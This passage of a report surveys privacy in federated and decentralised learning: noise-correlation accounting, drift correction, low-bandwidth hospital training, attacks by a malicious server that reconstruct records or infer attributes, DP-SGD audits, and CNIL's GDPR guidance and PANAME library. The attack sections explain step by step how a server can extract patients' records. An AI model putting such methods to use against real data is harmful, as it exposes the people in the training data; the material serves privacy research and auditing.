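The Muffliato analysis adds up the privacy loss from each message. This overstates the total, because successive messages contain much of the same data and the same noise. If a neighbour sent the same noisy number twice, the second copy would reveal nothing new, but simple addition would count the loss twice. In *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025) calculate the loss from all the messages together, using a technique from training on a central server.

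In that central setting, the model after each step reflects the sum of all gradients so far. If the gradients are the rows of a matrix G, the running sums are A·G, where A has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above. Ordinary private training adds fresh noise at each step, and the noise accumulates along with the gradients. Matrix factorisation splits A into B·C and releases A·G + B·Z, where Z is independent noise. With a suitable C, the noise added at a later step cancels part of the noise from earlier steps.

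A two-step example, in which each record enters only one step, shows the benefit. If each step adds independent noise of variance 1, the final sum has noise of variance 2. If the second step also subtracts half of the first step's noise, the sum contains half of the first noise term plus all of the second, with a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The subtraction also gives an observer more information about the first step's noise, so every variance must be scaled up by 1.25 to keep the same guarantee. The final variance is then 1.56, which is 22% below 2.

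In a decentralised network, the matrix also has to describe how gradients and noise spread from node to node. Bellet and colleagues write everything an observer learns as

O = A·G + B·Z

A and B are chosen to match what the observer can see. For local differential privacy, their rows cover every message in the network. For pairwise network privacy, they cover only the messages one node receives, and the calculation removes that node's own gradients, which it already knows. A third choice covers methods in which neighbours share secret noise. Previously, researchers needed a separate proof for each algorithm and each kind of observer.

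The existing theorems didn't apply to these matrices, which may be rectangular and contain redundant rows, so Bellet and colleagues proved a more general version. It requires the messages to be linear combinations of gradients and noise, with no message depending on future gradients. The guarantee holds even though each gradient depends on the results of earlier steps.

They recalculated the privacy loss of ordinary private gossip training on random networks of 100 nodes, a Facebook network of 148 people, a network of 271 PeerTube video servers, and the network of 15 Florentine families. For nodes one or two steps apart, the 2022 accounting by Cyffers and colleagues gave no improvement over local differential privacy, whereas the new bound was up to 10 times lower. From three steps on, the new bound was at least 100 times lower than the old one. These factors are for Rényi divergence, and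 in terms of epsilon the gains are closer to their square roots, roughly threefold and tenfold. Accuracy is unchanged because the algorithm and its noise stay the same.

The same framework led to a new training algorithm, MAFALDA-SGD. Before training, it computes the best pattern of noise over time for the given network. Each node correlates only its own noise terms, so nodes don't have to share secrets.

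The main test trained a small neural network to predict house prices from a dataset of 20,640 records with 8 features, spread at random over the Facebook network. At a fixed privacy budget, MAFALDA-SGD reduced the test loss by 31% on average over the last 50 steps. It could also reach a given loss with half the epsilon. The loss stayed above 6 for a simpler scheme that subtracts all of the previous step's noise. On handwritten characters, with different writers at each node, MAFALDA-SGD was again the most accurate private method at every budget.

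This gain and the one from tighter accounting don't simply multiply, because the MAFALDA-SGD tests assume that the attacker sees all messages, while the hundredfold improvement concerns a single distant node. Planning the noise also requires memory that grows with the square of the number of nodes times the number of steps, which would be an obstacle for 10,000 phones, though not for twenty hospitals.

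### When participants' data differ

The housing test spread data randomly across the nodes, which made each node's data similar. Data usually differ between hospitals, so every local step pulls the model further towards one hospital's patients. Correcting this drift takes more rounds, which require more noise for the same privacy budget.

Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, addressed the problem for federated learning with an honest-but-curious server. Their algorithm, DP-SCAFFOLD, adds privacy to an existing method for correcting drift. Each participant i keeps a record cᵢ of the average direction of its own recent updates, and the server keeps the overall average c. At every local step the participant moves along

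noisy gradient − cᵢ + c

This subtracts the participant's usual update direction and adds the group's. Because cᵢ is computed from gradients that already contain noise, the correction uses no extra privacy budget.

DP-SCAFFOLD clearly outperformed differentially private federated averaging when data differed, and its lead grew with the number of local steps. The comparisons used synthetic data and handwritten characters at budgets between 7.2 and 13, which are weak guarantees. At a budget of 3, on very uneven synthetic data with ten classes, the choice of local steps mattered a lot:

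| Local steps per round | Rounds the budget allowed | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 542 | 27% |
| 5 | 488 | 46% |
| 10 | 428 | 44% |
| 20 | 324 | 43% |
| 40 | 72 | 22% |

All these budgets describe what an outsider can learn from the final model. The server sees individual updates, so the guarantee against it is weaker. Under Noble and colleagues' formula, epsilon is larger for the server by a factor of about √(M/l), where M is the number of participants and l is the fraction that takes part in each round. With 100 participants and a fifth of them in each round, the factor is about 22. The participants would still have to place considerable trust in the server or add secure aggregation.

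### Smaller updates for hospital records

The total noise also grows with the size of the model, because every parameter a participant sends needs its own noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1, its total length is about 1,000 for a million parameters and about 71 for 5,000. Private training applies the same limit to the length of the update before noise in both cases, so sending fewer parameters makes the update much easier to distinguish from the noise.

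In *Constrained Differentially Private Federated Learning for Low-bandwidth Devices*, Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues (2021) built a method on this effect. Two of the four researchers worked in the Privatics team in Grenoble. The server first trains briefly on public data that resemble the participants' data and identifies which parameters change most. The participants then train only those parameters and leave the rest at their starting values. Restricting training to 0.5% of the parameters had a negligible effect on accuracy when no privacy noise was added.

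Because all participants update the same parameters, the method combines easily with secure aggregation, and each participant then needs to add only a small share of the noise. The method reduced traffic in both directions by up to 99.9%. In a 2021 conference paper, cited in *Practical Challenges in Differentially-Private Federated Survival Analysis of Medical Data* (2022), the same researchers applied private, low-bandwidth training to hospital records to predict in-hospital deaths.

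The method has two drawbacks for hospitals. First, it needs suitable public data to choose the parameters, and a poor choice would limit what the model can learn afterwards. Second, Kerkouche and colleagues' guarantee covers a participant's entire dataset, which is stronger than protecting single records but requires enough noise to hide any one participant's contribution. That contribution is tiny among thousands of phones, but in a federation of three hospitals it is about a third of the result, and noise that hides it would probably ruin the model.

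## Attacks on models, privacy audits and the work with CNIL

The protection a federation needs depends on what an attacker could extract. Giovanni Neglia of the Neo team and his partners have studied what the server, the best-placed observer in federated learning, could learn. They worked on two attacks, one that recovers whole records and one that infers a single missing fact about a person.

### Reconstructing records with a malicious server

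An honest-but-curious server has difficulty recovering exact records once an update mixes more than a few dozen of them. A malicious server can do much better because it chooses the parameters that the nodes train. In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) use this control to separate the records one at a time.

Their attack works on the first layer of a neural network, where each neuron responds to a record only if a weighted sum of the record's values exceeds a threshold set by the server. Other records contribute nothing to that neuron's part of the update.

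Suppose a hospital has three patients with these ages and blood pressures: 81 and 150, 64 and 130, 47 and 120. The neuron responds to age alone, and every patient above the threshold counts equally. The server lowers the threshold step by step:

| Age threshold | Total age | Total blood pressure | Number of patients | Difference from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 81 | 150 | 1 | 81 and 150 |
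| 60 | 145 | 280 | 2 | 64 and 130 |
| 40 | 192 | 400 | 3 | 47 and 120 |

Each difference is one patient's record. The server has to search for the right thresholds, and a layer of 1,000 neurons lets it try 1,000 in one round. If two neighbouring thresholds give the same totals, no record lies between them and the server drops that interval. In the next round it divides the remaining intervals more finely. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

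The real attack uses a random weighted sum instead of age. The server also sets the second layer so that each record's contribution stays the same from round to round, which the subtraction requires. The server needs only a rough idea of the range of the values, not a sample of similar data.

Some earlier attacks looked for a threshold that only one record passes. This works only for records at the outer edge of the data, and tables with few columns have few such records. If records with three columns are spread evenly through a ball, the expected number that these attacks can isolate grows no faster than the square root of the number of records.

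Diana and colleagues tested their attack on photographs and on smartphone motion recordings with 561 measurements each. They recovered every photograph in every batch after 10 rounds. For a node with 4,096 motion records and a layer of 1,000 neurons, they compared it with an earlier attack called Curious Abandon Honesty:

| Rounds | Records recovered, new attack | Records recovered, earlier attack |
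| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 31.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 99.1% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 2.2% |

Secure aggregation would not stop the attack. The server would receive only the sum of all the nodes' updates, but it could treat the whole federation as one large dataset and separate the records in the same way. This would expose the patients' data, though it would not necessarily reveal which hospital each patient came from. The only robust defence Diana and colleagues know of is for each node to add noise before sending its update. The noise blurs the differences between thresholds but, as usual, reduces accuracy.

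Code approval of the kind Fed-BioMed uses would probably not detect the attack either, because the attack changes only the parameters, not the code. However, the training method used in the prostate trial gave the hospitals some protection. The attack assumes that a node sends back one gradient computed on all its records, but those hospitals made 25 local updates per round. A server might get around several local steps by setting a tiny learning rate, but the attack's developers leave open how to handle updates on several small batches.

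### Inferring one attribute

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to infer the missing part. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) studies these attacks on models that predict a number, such as a medical bill. In their setting, the attacker knows the true value of that number and everything else in each targeted record except one sensitive attribute.

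Suppose a model predicts a yearly bill of €28,000 for a person if they smoke and €8,000 if they don't. The person's actual bill was €25,000, so the attacker infers that they smoke. For a linear model and a yes-or-no attribute, the share of correct guesses is at least

1 − 4E / θ²

where E is the model's mean squared error on the node's data and θ is the amount by which the attribute changes the prediction. If smoking adds €20,000 and the typical error is €4,000, at least 84% of the guesses are right.

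The best tool for attacking a node is a model that fits that node's records very closely. A passive attacker uses the last model the node sent to the server. If the model is linear and the node uses all its records at each step, the attacker can instead calculate the model that best fits the node's data, after seeing one more exchange than the model has parameters.

An active attacker, such as a malicious server, sends the node back a modified version of the node's own model instead of the averaged model. The node therefore keeps training on its own data alone, and its model fits that data more and more closely.

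The tests used small neural networks and three datasets. The first had 1,339 medical insurance records split between two nodes, and the attacker had to infer who smoked. The other two contained census income data, with ten nodes for Louisiana and 51 for the whole United States and Puerto Rico. In both, the attacker had to infer gender. The noise in the last two rows gives each record a privacy budget of 1.

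| Attack | Insurance | Louisiana | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier passive attack | 87% | 60% | 55% |
| New passive attack | 96% | 75% | 56% |
| New attack, 50 malicious rounds | 97% | 94% | 78% |
| New passive attack, with noise | 94% | 49% | 58% |
| New attack, 50 malicious rounds, with noise | 94% | 71% | 57% |

The rows with noise cover one randomly chosen node and the other rows cover all nodes, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The Louisiana figures also depend on how the researchers divided the data. They gave some nodes mostly rich men and poor women and the others mostly poor men and rich women, which makes gender easier to infer from income.

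Noise clearly weakened the active attack on the census data but hardly affected the one on smoking, probably because smoking raises medical bills for people in general, and differential privacy doesn't hide general facts. The 94% is therefore a poor measure of what a person risks by taking part, especially if most people in the data don't smoke, since guessing "non-smoker" for everyone would then usually be right.

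Secure aggregation is more useful here than against reconstruction, because it hides the individual node's model that the attack relies on. The attacker would have to use the shared model, which fits each node's data less closely. Diana and colleagues point out that secure aggregation also requires extra computation and prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, so it can't reject harmful ones from malicious participants.

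### From an attack to a lower bound on epsilon

The success rates of attacks are hard to compare across models and datasets. A privacy audit can convert them into a statement about epsilon, the privacy budget. The usual procedure relies on membership inference:

1. The auditor chooses a test record, often an unusual one.
2. The auditor trains the model many times and includes the record in about half of the runs, chosen at random.
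3. For each trained model, the attack guesses whether the record was included.
4. The auditor calculates the true positive rate (how often the attack answers "included" when the record was there) and the false positive rate (how often it answers "included" when the record was not).

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any set of results. The results that lead the attack to answer "included" are one such set, so

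true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

With a true positive rate of 20%, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, epsilon is at least ln(20), or about 3. If the developer had claimed an epsilon of 1, the audit would have disproved the claim, because the true positive rate could then be at most 2.7% at that false positive rate.

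The measured rates are only estimates. If they come from 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without, using the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval for each rate reduces the bound from 3 to about 2.3. Training a large model 2,000 times takes a lot of computation, so auditors look for statistical methods that need fewer runs.

An attack that does no better than chance has equal rates and gives a bound of ln(1) = 0. Since epsilon is never below 0, this tells the auditor nothing about how large it is. The model may be private or the attack may be weak. With the motion recordings, for example, someone who had tried only the earlier reconstruction attack would have recovered 2% of the records and might have thought the other 98% were safe.

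### When the auditor sees only the final model

The standard calculation of epsilon for DP-SGD, the usual private training method, assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step. Someone who downloads a published model sees only the last version. If this makes attacks harder, developers could claim a smaller epsilon or add less noise. Theorists have proved that it does for convex problems, which include training many simple models but not neural networks.

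Earlier audits of neural networks also suggested a benefit, because attacks on the final model gave bounds well below the theoretical maximum. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) showed that much of this gap came from weak attacks.

The earlier attacks added a mislabelled record to the training data and checked how well the final model fitted it. Cebere and colleagues instead choose the gradient directly, without constructing a record. They put the entire permitted gradient into a single parameter, step after step, and then check how far that parameter has moved by the end of training. In a large network, the genuine records barely move any one parameter, so the movement caused by the inserted gradient is easy to detect. In a network with only 68 parameters, they first have to simulate the training to find a parameter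 that the other records would barely change.

When the researchers inserted the gradient at all 250 steps, the lower bound matched the theoretical upper bound on an image dataset and nearly matched it on housing data. Hiding the intermediate models therefore gives no extra protection to a record used in every step.

When they inserted the test gradient only every 5th or 25th step, the attack still beat the earlier one but no longer reached the upper bound. To find out whether a stronger attack could close the gap, they studied an artificial case in which the attacker also designs the function that training minimises. The attacker inserts the test gradient once, at the first step, and the later steps push the model further in the direction that gradient sent it. With large batches relative to the noise, hiding the intermediate models again made no difference. With small batches it seemed to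 help, but the privacy loss levelled off above zero however long training continued.

This last result also matters for erasure. One way to remove a record from a model is to continue noisy training until the record's influence fades, but this can't guarantee complete removal for neural networks.

Cebere and colleagues assume an attacker who knows a great deal, including the starting parameters, all the other records and the order in which training uses them. Few real attackers would know this much, but differential privacy is meant to protect even against those who do. A hospital therefore should not claim a smaller epsilon just because it publishes only its final model.

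### The Lille sandbox project

Hospitals that train models together also need to know what the law requires. In 2021 CNIL selected a project by Lille University Hospital and the Magnet team for its first "sandbox", a programme that gives several months of legal and technical support to organisations with new uses of personal data. The two partners wanted to use federated learning for clinical studies across several hospitals' data warehouses, which are databases of hospital records collected for reuse.

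CNIL received 60 applications. A committee of its own members and outside experts interviewed seven applicants, four of whom received the fullest support, according to ActuIA. The sandbox did not exempt anyone from the GDPR. CNIL published the lessons from the Lille project on 28 July 2023, alongside those from three other digital health projects, according to its *Digital health and EdTech* (2023).

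### When a model counts as anonymous

A trained model may fall under the GDPR if someone can extract personal data from it. Everyone who handles the model then has obligations, including hospitals that only use it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on when a model falls under the GDPR.

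CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) summarises the opinion and turns it into a procedure. A model designed to produce information about the people in its training data always contains personal data. Authorities decide case by case whether any other model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify people in the training data from the model's parameters or extract their data by querying it.

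In June 2024, CNIL opened a consultation on how the GDPR applies to AI models. Its *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025) summarises the responses. CNIL published recommendations on when the GDPR applies to models on 22 July 2025, according to its *Artificial intelligence* news page. The guidance sheet that sets out the procedure is dated 5 January 2026.

Under that guidance, the likelihood of extracting personal data must be insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This depends on the cost and time of an attack, the extra information an attacker could get, and the available technology. The developer also has to consider people who might gain unauthorized access to the model.

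The developer first looks for warning signs, such as names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. One of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' locations and medical histories. Some areas have few patients, so the model may memorise their unusual records, and this risk alone is enough reason to test it with attacks.

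Most models trained on personal data will need such tests. CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In another of its examples, a hospital further trains a language model, originally trained on public text, on medical reports in which codes replace the patients' names. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that was in the public text. The hospital can stop testing and treat the medical reports as equally exposed, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed they are.

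Language models make this testing difficult. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) distinguishes between extracting text a model has memorised and inferring whether a text was in its training data. It warns that the second, membership inference, may be impractical because there are so many possible inputs to check.

CNIL recognises that a model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another, so a few failed attacks don't prove that a model is anonymous. It gives no number below which the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant. The legal test considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, whereas the attacker in Cebere and colleagues' audit of epsilon knows every other training record, which a real attacker is unlikely to have. A high epsilon in such an audit therefore doesn't prove that a model contains personal data in the legal sense.

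The guidance covers models and the systems around them but does not separately address the updates that hospitals exchange during training. By the same reasoning, an update could hardly count as anonymous if the server can read a patient's record from it.

A developer may be able to keep a non-anonymous model inside a system that restricts access and filters the answers. Using the system may then fall outside the GDPR, but only after the developer has tested the system itself against attacks. If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer has to assess whether this is a data breach and, if it puts people at risk, notify CNIL within 72 hours. A developer who did a sound analysis and could not have foreseen the attack isn't necessarily at fault, but CNIL may still require the developer to retrain or remove the model.

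### PANAME

Few companies or hospitals can carry out these tests easily. The research is scattered, much of the published code is unsuitable for everyday use, and there is no standard way to run the attacks. PANAME, short for "Privacy Auditing of AI Models", is an 18-month project to build a software library for the purpose. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced it on 26 June 2025 and set out the division of work:

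| Partner | Role |
| --- | --- |
| PEReN, the French state's digital regulation unit | Develops most of the library |
| ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency | Contributes expertise on attacks |
| iPoP, the Inria-led research project on data protection | Leads the scientific work |
| CNIL | Steers the project and provides the legal framework |

CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to test the library, describes three families of attack. In membership inference, an attacker can train "shadow models" on their own data, some with a given record and some without it, to learn how a model behaves in each case. In attribute inference, the attacker tries possible values for a missing fact and picks the one that makes the model most confident. In model inversion, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until, for example, a face recognition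 model identifies it as a particular person. The result is often a blurred but recognisable face.

These attacks target models after training. A federation that wants to guard against a malicious server during training would need other tests.

The call went out in February 2026 to public and private organisations in the European Union. Participation was unpaid. Applicants had to describe their model and data, and say whether the library could load the model directly, query it through an interface or work from stored predictions. The partners also asked whether applicants could supply shadow models, which may be a serious obstacle for large models because each shadow model requires another training run.

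Testing a model may involve processing personal data, since a successful attack extracts some. CNIL treats the tests as scientific research but requires participants to work in a secure environment and not to use the results to make decisions about individuals.

The partners scheduled a launch workshop for 13 April 2026, to be followed by a first round of tests and possibly a second, more detailed round with the most active participants. They planned to publish the library in autumn 2026, at least partly as open source. In early December 2026, near the end of the 18-month project, the library did not appear to be public yet.
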